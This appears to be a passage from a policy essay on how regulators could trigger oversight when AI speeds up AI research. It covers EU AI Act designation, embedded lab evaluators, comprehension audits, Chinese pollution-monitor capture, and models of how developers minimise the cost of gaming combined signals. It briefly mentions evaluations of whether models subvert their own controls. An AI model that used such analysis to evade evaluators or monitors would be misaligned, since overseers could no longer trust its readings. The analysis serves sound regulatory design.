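How much a basket helps also depends on who compiles the figures. If one company compiles all five signals, adding a sixth from that company would help much less than having someone else compile one of the five.

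### The EU AI Act's mixture

The EU AI Act combines a numerical threshold with the power to exercise judgement. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act's strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed figure. Because that comparison is hard to make, the Act relies on a presumption that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have such capabilities.

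A developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. It can then argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the strict category. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the evidence but also chooses which of it to present.

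The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption does not cover. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters in the model
- the quality or size of its training data
- the computation used to train it, or a stand-in such as the estimated cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output it handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
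- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- its number of registered end users

The annex gives its criteria no weights, and its only cut-off is 10,000 business users. It is therefore a composite trigger in which officials use their judgement to combine the signals. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give it the required notice, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* sets out.

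The Commission does not appear to have designated any model this way yet. It had an obvious candidate in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had built a leading model at a fraction of the usual cost. A Commission spokesperson told Out-Law that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement the threshold. An unused power may still deter developers from stopping just under the threshold, but there is no record yet of how they respond to it.

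The list is also poorly suited to acceleration. None of the seven criteria measures how much of a developer's own research AI carries out. The closest is the one on evaluations, and guidance from the European Commission states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Two other criteria count users, but a model that a lab keeps for its own researchers has no customers.

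### Attaching duties to the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than models, as financial regulation often does. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and the trigger could instead be based on compute spending alone.

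Part of their case is that developers can game a training-compute threshold. The law has to define what counts toward the total, and each possible definition gives developers another way to keep a model just below the threshold. In one example involving AI acceleration, a lab uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model that falls under the threshold. The law would have to settle whether the new model inherits the first one's duties, and whether it would matter if human researchers had contributed half the idea. If the duties belong to the company, nobody has to answer these questions, because the lab has the duties either way.

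They also warn against triggers that refer directly to a model's dangerous properties, because developers would then have a reason not to look for them. The same problem could affect any acceleration threshold that relies on a lab's own studies, since a lab that never measures how much AI speeds up its research has no figure to report.

A large developer would find it hard to stay under a spending line. One that spends $5 billion a year on research would have to cut that spending by four-fifths. It might instead divide the spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one. A sudden reorganization would also be easy to notice because so few companies work at the frontier.

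Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried about companies the trigger would miss. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, regulating only the biggest spenders would not be enough, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. Acceleration could make the problem worse, since a small lab with excellent AI researchers might do the work of a much larger one while spending under $1 billion.

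A spending trigger also can't detect faster research, because a lab's research could go twice as fast on the same budget. The trigger determines which companies must open their records, and the paper suggests that those companies report regularly on new capabilities and disclose major decisions between reports. Regulators would still need some way to check those reports.

### Evaluators inside the labs

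In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders some of the access they would need. This is usually called embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November for a workshop on the subject, defines it as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the relevant evidence because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company wants expert, independent evaluators, which rules out anyone who holds equity in it. It is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting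 firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR team members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what it can see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners but noted that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same level of access as employees.

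Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026 that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its promises under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible.

Evaluators inside a lab can spot several kinds of gaming that are hard to see from outside. For example, an evaluator who sees how researchers use a model every day can notice if the official tests used weaker settings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks. These can arise while a lab uses the model internally, and they often depend as much on the lab's procedures as on the model. Research automation is this kind of risk because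 it happens inside the company and may never appear in a product.

However, nobody has asked these evaluators to operate an acceleration threshold. Apollo's pilot examines whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, not how fast research is going. Neither company commits in the announcements to slowing down if the evaluators find something alarming.

### Auditing what people understand

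*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes attaching a consequence to what embedded auditors find. Its starting point is that existing measures of research automation, including those that Chan and colleagues proposed, lack "a crisp gate". The measures show trends, often with a delay, but nobody has said what reading would be too high.

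Anthropic reported that as of August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The figure doesn't show whether 26% is acceptable or 50% would be too much, or whether the person who approved the work understood it. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that the paper cites, one doubted that any line would help: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

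Bodkin and colleagues would base the threshold on whether people understand the research. An auditor selects a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to the training method, and gives short notice to the people responsible, who then explain it in a meeting like a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. As a group, they must thoroughly understand the design, implementation and process, and know the results well. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, because the field can't do that yet.

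The work can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. If it fails, the team must stop developing it, and the lab must hold back any system that depends on it, even from internal use, until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

Several rules are meant to stop teams from cramming. Auditors look for evidence that somebody understood the work when the lab approved it, and they can mark down rehearsed answers. If the team delays the meeting past the deadline, the work goes on hold, as it would after a failed audit. A team could still prepare by always understanding its research, which is what the audit is meant to encourage.

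Sampling keeps the cost down, but it finds failures more reliably when they are common. If a quarter of a lab's work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99%. These figures assume that failures are independent.

The consequence of failing is clear, but the measurement depends on judgment. Two auditors could disagree about whether a researcher understands an experiment well enough, and the proposal includes an appeals process for such disputes. The test would also miss a rapid speed-up in a lab whose staff understood all of its work. That would be safer than a speed-up nobody understood, but a government that needs time to prepare would still want to know about it. Outsiders do the grading, but the lab's own research leaders enforce the halt,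 and the auditors monitor whether they comply.

### China's air monitors

China's switch to automatic air pollution monitors, meant to produce honest data, tests the third view. Before the switch, local officials supplied the readings, and city leaders' careers depended partly on meeting environmental targets. Cities switched on different dates. If the old readings were accurate, reported pollution should have been about the same just before and just after each switch, because changing the monitors didn't change the air.

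In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with 654 regression discontinuity designs, each estimating the jump in readings at the moment of the switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the old readings had led people to protect themselves less than they would have wanted.

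The jump is large, but cheating may not explain all of it, since automatic instruments may also make fewer honest mistakes. More importantly for the third view, automation changed how cities took the readings, but local environmental bureaus still ran the stations until 2016. The result is therefore better evidence for using data that is hard to alter than for handing measurement to outsiders. American regulators took the first approach when they began taking nursing homes' staffing figures from payroll records.

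Handing measurement to outsiders had a more mixed result. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) studies what happened when the central government took control of the stations from the cities. Local officials had been spraying water near the sensors, and some in Xi'an had stuffed cotton into the sensors themselves. The government hired and paid six private firms to run the stations, and gave each firm cities in several distant provinces so that it would not grow close to local officials.

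Cities could still offer the firms other business, and many did. The probability that a city had given a contract to the firm running its monitors rose 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such a contract, reported pollution fell 3% to 5%, while satellite measurements of the same air showed no significant change. The increase in contracts came from cities whose party secretary was 57 or younger, and so still eligible for promotion. Penalties against polluters near the stations also fell relative to penalties against polluters farther away.

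The stations reported fine particles, coarser particles and an overall air quality index, and all three improved after the contracts. A basket of those three signals would have given no protection, because the same firm supplied them all. The satellite data exposed the problem because they came from a different source. This supports the view that the source of a signal matters, but it also supports having at least two signals.

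The distortion under the private firms was much smaller than the 35% jump at automation, though the two figures come from different periods and the second step started from better data. Neither study compares a single measure with a composite, so they can't show that who measures matters more than how many signals there are. AI acceleration is also harder to measure than PM10. Scientists agree on what PM10 is, and China had nearly 1,500 stations to compare, while an AI regulator would have only a few labs, no agreed definition of what to measure, and no satellite data to check against. The closest substitute for satellite data might be a cloud provider's records or a second evaluator who doesn't work with the first.

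### Discretion, capture and access

Critics of the third view object that it gives officials too much discretion. ARI, an American advocacy group, wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Developers can't plan around criteria they have never seen, and officials could use this power to favour one company over another.

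The EU's approach partly addresses this. The criteria for designation are public, and a developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider. But the criteria have no weights or cut-offs, so a developer still can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies, which is partly why the designation power works against gaming. This uncertainty does less harm if designation leads to inspections and safety duties than if it leads straight to a ban. Heim and Koessler's principle of matching the consequence to the quality of the measurement applies here too.

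Capture is the other danger of discretion, especially in proposals to let the AI industry police itself. One such proposal under consideration in the American government is a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Lawfare argues that every regulatory scheme can be captured and that careful design is the best protection. In its version, a government agency would supervise the body, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court.

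China's experience suggests that rules to keep monitors independent have to cover more than the monitoring contract. Officials there had foreseen capture and made sure that cities did not pay their monitors, but they left the monitoring firms free to sell the cities other things. For AI, closing this gap would mean barring evaluators from selling other services to the labs they assess. That could matter for an evaluator like Accenture, which has a large consulting business. But a ban might leave fewer qualified evaluators willing to do the work. Fisman and colleagues speculate that the Chinese government avoided one for this reason.

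Evaluators also depend on the lab for access. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that many developers hesitate to grant deep access because of security concerns, and that people often overlook evaluators' own need for privacy. A lab that can see an evaluator's tests can prepare its model for them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

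One reply is to make the limits public. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what the team could not examine. This helps only if a lab faces consequences for refusing. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* describes a discouraging record, arguing that all three leading developers have weakened or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them.

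A legal right to inspect would give evaluators a firmer position. The European Commission has had that right since August 2, 2026, and can also restrict models' access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they were divided evenly among ten developers, each developer would have fewer than four evaluators, while METR alone has six people inside Anthropic.

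## How the combining rule changes the cost of avoiding a trigger

Even an honest, well-staffed evaluator needs a rule for turning several readings into one decision. That rule determines which readings a developer would have to change to avoid the trigger, and therefore the cost of avoiding it. A small model shows how much that cost can vary between rules. Its costs are invented, so only the comparisons matter.

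### A model of avoidance

Suppose a regulator puts several signals on a common scale, where a higher reading suggests faster AI research. A developer can lower the reading of signal i by dᵢ units, without slowing its research, at a cost of cᵢdᵢ²/2, where cᵢ is higher for signals that are harder to manipulate. The cost covers whatever the developer loses, including staff time, a worse product and the risk of embarrassment. Because it grows with the square of the distortion, lowering a reading by 20 units costs four times as much as lowering it by 10. This seems reasonable, since a larger change is harder to pass off as ordinary variation.

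Now suppose the regulator acts on a weighted average of the signals, where signal i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1. If the honest average is E units above the trigger, the developer wants the lowest-cost set of distortions dᵢ that satisfies Σwᵢdᵢ = E.

In the cheapest set, the last bit of reduction in the average costs the same whichever signal it comes from. Otherwise the developer could save money by relying more on the cheaper signal. Taking one more unit off signal i costs about cᵢdᵢ and lowers the average by wᵢ, so the cost per unit of the average is cᵢdᵢ/wᵢ. Setting this equal to the same number λ for every signal gives dᵢ = λwᵢ/cᵢ. The weighted distortions must add up to E, so λ = E/S, where S = Σwᵢ²/cᵢ. Putting these distortions back into the cost formula gives the lowest possible cost of avoidance:

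E²/(2S)

The developer moves a signal most when it has a large weight and is easy to move. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ian Ball, 2019) found the same pattern in a model of scores such as credit ratings, where people distort each feature in proportion to its weight times their ability to distort it.

### Three signals and four rules

In this example, three signals are each 10 units over their own lines: a staff survey about how much AI speeds up research (c = 1), a benchmark index (c = 4) and audited compute (c = 100). If the regulator used only one signal, bringing it down to its line would cost the developer 50 for the survey, 200 for the index or 5,000 for compute.

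If all three signals must fire before the regulator acts, the developer only has to suppress the survey, for 50. Any rule that requires several conditions at once has this weakness, including the American chip export rule of 2022, which required two. If two of the three signals must fire, the developer has to suppress the survey and the index, for 250. If any one signal is enough, it has to suppress all three, for 5,250.

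With an equally weighted average, S is (1 + 1/4 + 1/100)/9, or 0.14, and the cost of avoidance is 100/0.28, or about 357. The developer lowers the survey by 23.8 units, the index by 6.0 and compute by only 0.2. Compute stays nearly 10 units above its line, but the survey ends up almost 14 below its line, which offsets this in the average.

Part of this ranking holds whatever the costs are, if the regulator sets the average's trigger at the weighted average of the separate lines. An average can't cost more to avoid than a rule that any one signal can trigger, because bringing every signal down to its line also brings the average down to its trigger. An all-must-fire rule can't cost more to avoid than an average, because bringing the average down to its trigger leaves at least one signal at or below its line. A two-of-three rule can cost more or less to avoid than an average. If nearly all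 the weight were on the survey, the average would cost only a little over 50 to avoid.

A developer will game a rule only if doing so costs less than crossing the trigger. If crossing it led to a delay that cost the developer 1,000, the developer would game every rule here except the one that any single signal can trigger. If it led to a reporting duty that cost 40, the developer would game none of them.

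### What a cheap signal does to an average

Averaging in a signal that is easy to distort can make a trigger much weaker. Suppressing audited compute costs 5,000 when it is the only signal. If the regulator averages it equally with the staff survey, avoiding the trigger costs only about 198, because the developer can leave compute alone and push the survey down by nearly 20 units. The regulator has more information, but the trigger costs about one twenty-fifth as much to avoid. Kaplan argues informally that loss costs little to distort and finished capability costs a lot. That is a claim about c, so an average of the two would have this weakness.

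The effect of adding a signal to an average depends on its weight as well as its cost. When two signals are equally far over their lines, adding a signal with cost c′ to a signal with cost c makes the trigger easier to avoid only if the new signal's weight exceeds 2c′/(c + c′). When the survey is added to compute, that weight is about 2%. In the three-signal example, the weights that maximize the cost of avoidance are proportional to the signals' costs, at roughly 1% for the survey, 4% for the index and 95% for compute. With these weights, the average costs 5,250 to avoid, the same as the any-one-fires rule.

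However, the cost-weighted average is little more than a compute threshold, and a signal that is hard to fake is useful only if it responds to the risk. Suppose better algorithms let the developer speed up its research while compute stays 5 units below its line and the other two signals stay 10 above theirs. The cost-weighted average then stays below its trigger without any gaming. The equally weighted average still fires, but costs only 89 to avoid. The any-one-fires rule costs 250 to avoid, because the developer still has to suppress both signals that are above their lines.

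One way to prevent such offsetting is to give each signal its own gate. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes this for high-risk AI systems, so that high accuracy can't make up for poor human control. A trigger that fires when any one signal crosses its threshold prevents offsetting in the same way.

### The price in false alarms

A rule that triggers when any one signal crosses its threshold also catches more harmless developers than a rule that requires every signal to cross. Suppose each signal wrongly crosses its threshold for 5% of harmless developers, and the errors are independent. With three signals, the any-signal rule catches 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of harmless developers, while the every-signal rule catches about one in 8,000.

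This makes the earlier comparison unfair, because a regulator could make any rule harder to avoid by accepting more false alarms. A fairer comparison sets the lines so that each rule wrongly catches 5% of harmless labs. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 units, the lines for the any-one-fires rule have to rise by about 2.4 units, while those for the all-must-fire rule can fall by about 6.5.

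| Rule | Cost of avoidance | Harmless labs caught | Cost of avoidance if each rule catches 5% of harmless labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must fire | 50 | 0.01% | 137 |
| Two of three | 250 | 0.7% | 404 |
| Equally weighted average | 357 | 0.2% | 649 |
| Any one fires | 5,250 | 14% | about 3,050 |

The gap between the any-one-fires rule and the others shrinks considerably, but the order stays the same. The any-one-fires rule still costs the most to avoid because of audited compute. If the most expensive signal in the basket had a cost of 4 instead of 100, avoiding the any-one-fires rule would cost about 260, less than avoiding the two-of-three rule (404) or the average (about 545).

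### One act that moves several signals

In the model so far, the developer has to manipulate each signal separately. If a single act lowers all three readings and costs no more than lowering the survey alone, then no rule in the example costs more than 50 to avoid, and the basket is no harder to game than the survey by itself. If the act affects only the survey and the index, the two-of-three rule costs at most 50 to avoid instead of 250, but the any-one-fires rule still costs about 5,000 because the developer has to lower compute separately.

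Manipulating one signal could also make another harder to manipulate if an auditor checks whether the figures are consistent. Manipulating them together would then cost more than the sum of the separate costs, and a basket would be harder to game than it is in the model.

Labs could also avoid a trigger by splitting work between models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that by randomizing between systems, providers can game a standard based on a model's worst accuracy for any subgroup. An any-one-fires trigger has a similar form, since it depends on the most alarming reading. Suppose each line is at 70, and a lab has one model that scores 80 on coding and 50 on designing experiments, and another with the opposite scores. Each model would fire the trigger, but an even mixture of the two averages 65 on both tests and would not. The regulator can close this gap by applying the lines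 to each model separately instead of to the lab's average.

### A fixed penalty for being caught

With quadratic costs, small distortions cost very little. A developer one unit over the line on the survey can hide the excess at a cost of 0.5. If it also faces an expected penalty of 100 for manipulating any signal, however slightly, the cost rises to 100.5. A fixed penalty therefore does most to deter developers that are just over a line.

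An expected penalty can also change which signals a developer manipulates. Suppose the developer expects a separate penalty of 100 for each signal it touches. Under the average, the cheapest plan changes from spreading the distortion over all three signals to lowering the survey alone by 30 units, for a total cost of 550. An auditor may find the distortion easier to see when it is all in one signal. With the same penalties, the all-must-fire rule costs 150 to avoid and the any-one-fires rule costs 5,550, so penalties of this size don't make up for a badly designed combining rule. A much larger penalty could, if detection were likely enough.

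### When the developer really slows down

So far the developer has only been able to fake its readings. A real developer can also slow its research, which is what the trigger is meant to achieve. Suppose slowing research lowers all three readings by r units at a cost of 30r². Reaching the lines this way alone would cost 3,000.

The lowest-cost response usually combines a real slowdown with gaming. Under the any-one-fires rule, the developer gets about 6.4 of the 10 units from a real slowdown and fakes the rest, at a total cost of about 1,900. The real slowdown accounts for only 1.1 units under the equally weighted average, 0.8 under the two-of-three rule, and 0.2 under the all-must-fire rule. A rule that costs more to game therefore leads to more real slowdown, even if the developer is no more honest.

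This result depends on restraint lowering every reading equally. If a lab slowed the risky part of its research but kept using its chips for other work, its compute reading would stay the same. That reading would still trigger an any-one-fires rule, so the lab would have less reason to slow down.

### Effort moves to what nobody measures

A developer can also shift effort to research that the signals don't cover. The standard analysis of this problem, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), models an employment contract in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

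In the paper's example, a homeowner can check whether a building contractor finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. A bonus for punctuality would draw the contractor's attention away from these, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

This result depends on several assumptions. Pay rises linearly with measured performance, and the contractor's costs depend only on the total attention spent, so time on one task substitutes perfectly for time on another. The job is worth nothing without the unmeasured work, and the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. If the tasks help each other instead of competing, the case for rewarding the measurable one gets stronger. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, it is safe to reward a teacher for basic skills.

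An acceleration trigger penalizes high readings instead of rewarding them, but it can shift effort in the same way. A cap on compute makes better data and algorithms more attractive. Tracking compute without attaching any consequence to it would be the equivalent of the fixed wage, and would remove the incentive to substitute. This would keep compute readings more reliable, but it would also remove the pressure to slow down, and a lab that wants to move fast has no obvious counterpart to the contractor's willingness to do good work without a bonus.

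Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest another option for an employer who can't measure the main job well, which is to restrict the activities that compete with it. A government could similarly restrict a risky use of AI directly. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a lab uses a new internal model to develop stronger AI does this, since it applies regardless of the signals. Someone would still have to check that the lab was waiting.

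### Giving manipulable data less weight

A regulator that keeps an easily gamed signal still has to decide how much weight to give it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to estimate a quantity from a reading that people can distort. Each person has a natural reading η and a gaming ability γ. If the decision gives the reading a weight of β, the reading becomes η + βγ, because people distort the reading more when it counts for more.

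In the worked example, η and γ are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. After the decision-maker corrects for the averages, the mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from underusing real differences between people, and the second is the error from differences in how much they game.

A naive decision-maker gives the reading a weight of β = 1, which would be right if nobody gamed. The error is then 1, no better than ignoring the reading. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the weight as people adapt settles at about 0.68, with an error of 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, which reduces the error to 0.29. Setting the weight slightly below the re-estimated value discourages gaming, and the improvement in the data outweighs the loss from underusing them.

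The hard part is keeping the weight at 0.59. At that weight, people game less and the data improve, so a new statistical estimate would put the weight at 0.74. A regulator that adopted the new estimate would bring the gaming back. Writing the weights into a rule that officials can't easily revise would help, but it would also make adapting to changes in research methods harder.

This argument depends on labs differing in how easily they can game a signal. If every lab lowered its survey result by exactly 10 units, the regulator could add 10 back and lose no information, although an honest lab would then look faster than it was. Labs probably do differ, and the regulator probably doesn't know by how much. The model also assumes that decisions change smoothly with the reading. A trigger changes the decision only at the threshold, so a lab far above or below it may have no reason to game at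 all.

Ball extends the analysis to several features. When their errors are unrelated, the best score gives every feature some positive weight, including the easiest to distort. A feature gets more weight if it is more accurate, or if people differ less in their ability to distort it. Compared with the weights a statistician would recommend after seeing the resulting data, the best score underweights some features to discourage gaming and overweights others so that it remains correct on average. An easily distorted staff survey might therefore deserve a small weight in an average, which is more consistent with the 2% limit in the earlier example than with leaving the survey out.

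In Ball's model, it also helps if the decision-maker sees only the total score, because someone who could see the separate features would be tempted to reweight them afterwards. But auditors need the separate readings to notice when signals are inconsistent. A regulator could have auditors examine the parts while the official who decides on the response uses only the published formula.

Ball also finds that, when the decision-maker sees the features directly, decisions become less accurate as the people being scored have more at stake. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that crude measures should lead only to light duties. A trigger that stops a training run gives a developer more reason to distort the readings than one that requires a report.

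Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that making a metric harder, but not impossible, to game can increase gaming when the metric sets prices such as wages or credit terms. This happens when most of the variation in the metric initially comes from gaming, because people's trust in the metric grows faster than its vulnerability falls. A light audit of the staff survey could have this effect if regulators responded by giving the survey much more weight.

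The advice to underuse manipulable data has an important exception. In Frankel and Kartik's main model, gaming is useless and the decision-maker wants only accuracy. They note that a decision-maker who also wants to encourage the measured behaviour would give the data more weight. A regulator that mainly wants restraint might therefore give a signal more weight if the usual way to lower it is to slow down.

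### When different people supply the signals

In these models, one party controls all its own readings. If separate evaluators supply the readings, the combining rule also affects whether one of them can manipulate the result. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) finds that a panel member can manipulate an average by exaggerating but cannot manipulate a median, in the paper's formal sense.

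A two-of-three rule is a median rule, because the middle of three readings is above the threshold exactly when at least two of them are. Suppose the threshold is 70 and three evaluators each measure 80. If one of them reports 20 instead, the average falls to 60 and a trigger based on the average doesn't fire, but the median is still 80, so a two-of-three trigger does. Under an all-must-fire rule, the single low report would also prevent the trigger from firing. The two-of-three rule loses its protection if one developer can influence all three evaluators.

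### Keeping the weights secret

A regulator could also publish the signals without saying how much each one counts. The idea dates back to at least 1830, when Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole subject if they didn't know which part the examiners would test.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this helps. In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier, and the employer wants a reasonable balance between them. Under any published pay formula of the simple kind they study, at least one type of worker neglects a task. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random between two formulas, each favouring a different task, and reveal the choice only after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk then puts effort into both tasks to insure against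 either choice.

An employer who keeps the weights secret has to pay the worker for bearing the extra risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme does better if the worker has no private information about the tasks, if the worker isn't sufficiently averse to risk, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance between tasks. Secret weights do best when, for example, the worker is very averse to risk and the employer can measure the results accurately. Ball likewise finds that random weights don't help when the people being scored are indifferent to risk.

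The three-signal example shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the regulator will toss a coin and look only at the survey or only at audited compute, and the trigger would cost the developer 1,000. A developer that is indifferent to risk suppresses the survey for 50, leaves compute alone and avoids the trigger half the time. If the regulator instead announced that it would look only at compute, avoiding the trigger would cost 5,000, so the developer would always cross it. Secrecy therefore works less well for the regulator here than a published rule based on the better signal. The result is reversed if the trigger would cost the developer 6,000. The developer would then pay 5,000 to avoid the published compute rule, but under the coin toss it would still suppress only the survey and would be caught half the time.

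It isn't clear how risk-averse AI companies are. One that depends on its next model to raise money might give up a lot for certainty, while one that is already risking everything on faster research might not. Companies could also guess differently about the weights. Ball warns that this might make decisions less accurate, because the scores would partly reflect which companies guessed well.

Weights are also hard to keep secret. A lab can learn something about the formula from each decision, especially if it crosses a trigger with one high reading and several low ones. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools improved their positions in the *U.S. News* rankings by creating jobs for their own graduates and cutting full-time places to raise median test scores. The publisher had disclosed its weights, but in 2010 it signalled that it would become less open about its methods, which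 it could do easily because a magazine doesn't have to justify a ranking in court.

A government that restricts a company has to justify its decision, and ARI's objections to unspecified release criteria also apply to secret weights. Courts sometimes accept vague standards, and Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who think vagueness reduces the gaming of tax rules. But a company can usually obtain the reasons for a decision and challenge them, which is hard if they depend on an unpublished formula. Secrecy would also make it harder to follow the advice of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that thresholds should match the purpose of the regulation, because the public couldn't see the threshold.

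Regulators can keep some of the benefit of surprise by publishing the signals, thresholds and combining rule, but not which test questions they will use or which projects they will inspect. Developers would know what the rule required and still have to prepare for all of it. This is closer to Bentham's examination, where the candidates knew the syllabus. Withholding these details would make a benchmark index harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't fix an average that gives too much weight to a signal that is easy to manipulate.

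## Whether developers have stayed below compute and chip limits

The costs in that model were invented, but governments have set two kinds of real thresholds. Several laws impose duties on developers whose AI models exceed a certain amount of training compute, and since 2022 the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. The evidence is much better for chips, because manufacturers publish specifications that anyone can compare with the rule, while developers rarely publish their training compute.

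### The compute lines in law

The EU AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that is more than 10^25 operations.

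California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A developer with a model above the threshold is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the National Law Review, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but large frontier developers have the most demanding duties. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating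 the Frontier* (2026).

Both main thresholds could change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating its threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the state's definitions. It must favour simple definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply.

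When the American executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, it was well above the compute used to train any existing model. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), no known model had crossed it by the end of 2024, while about 20 appeared to have crossed 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 2 models had crossed 10^26 by April 2025 and about 30 had crossed 10^25. On that trend, most leading models would have been above 10^26 by late 2026.

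### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

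The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind leading models, replied there that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed the figure.

Nesov, a careful outsider working from prices and hardware, earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks several of them probably took fewer than 10^26. If so, the earlier estimate was too high by a factor of three or more for those models. Such estimates are difficult partly because the number of operations depends on whether the chips use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Many chips do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so a month of training on the same chips can produce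 two quite different totals. California's definition counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

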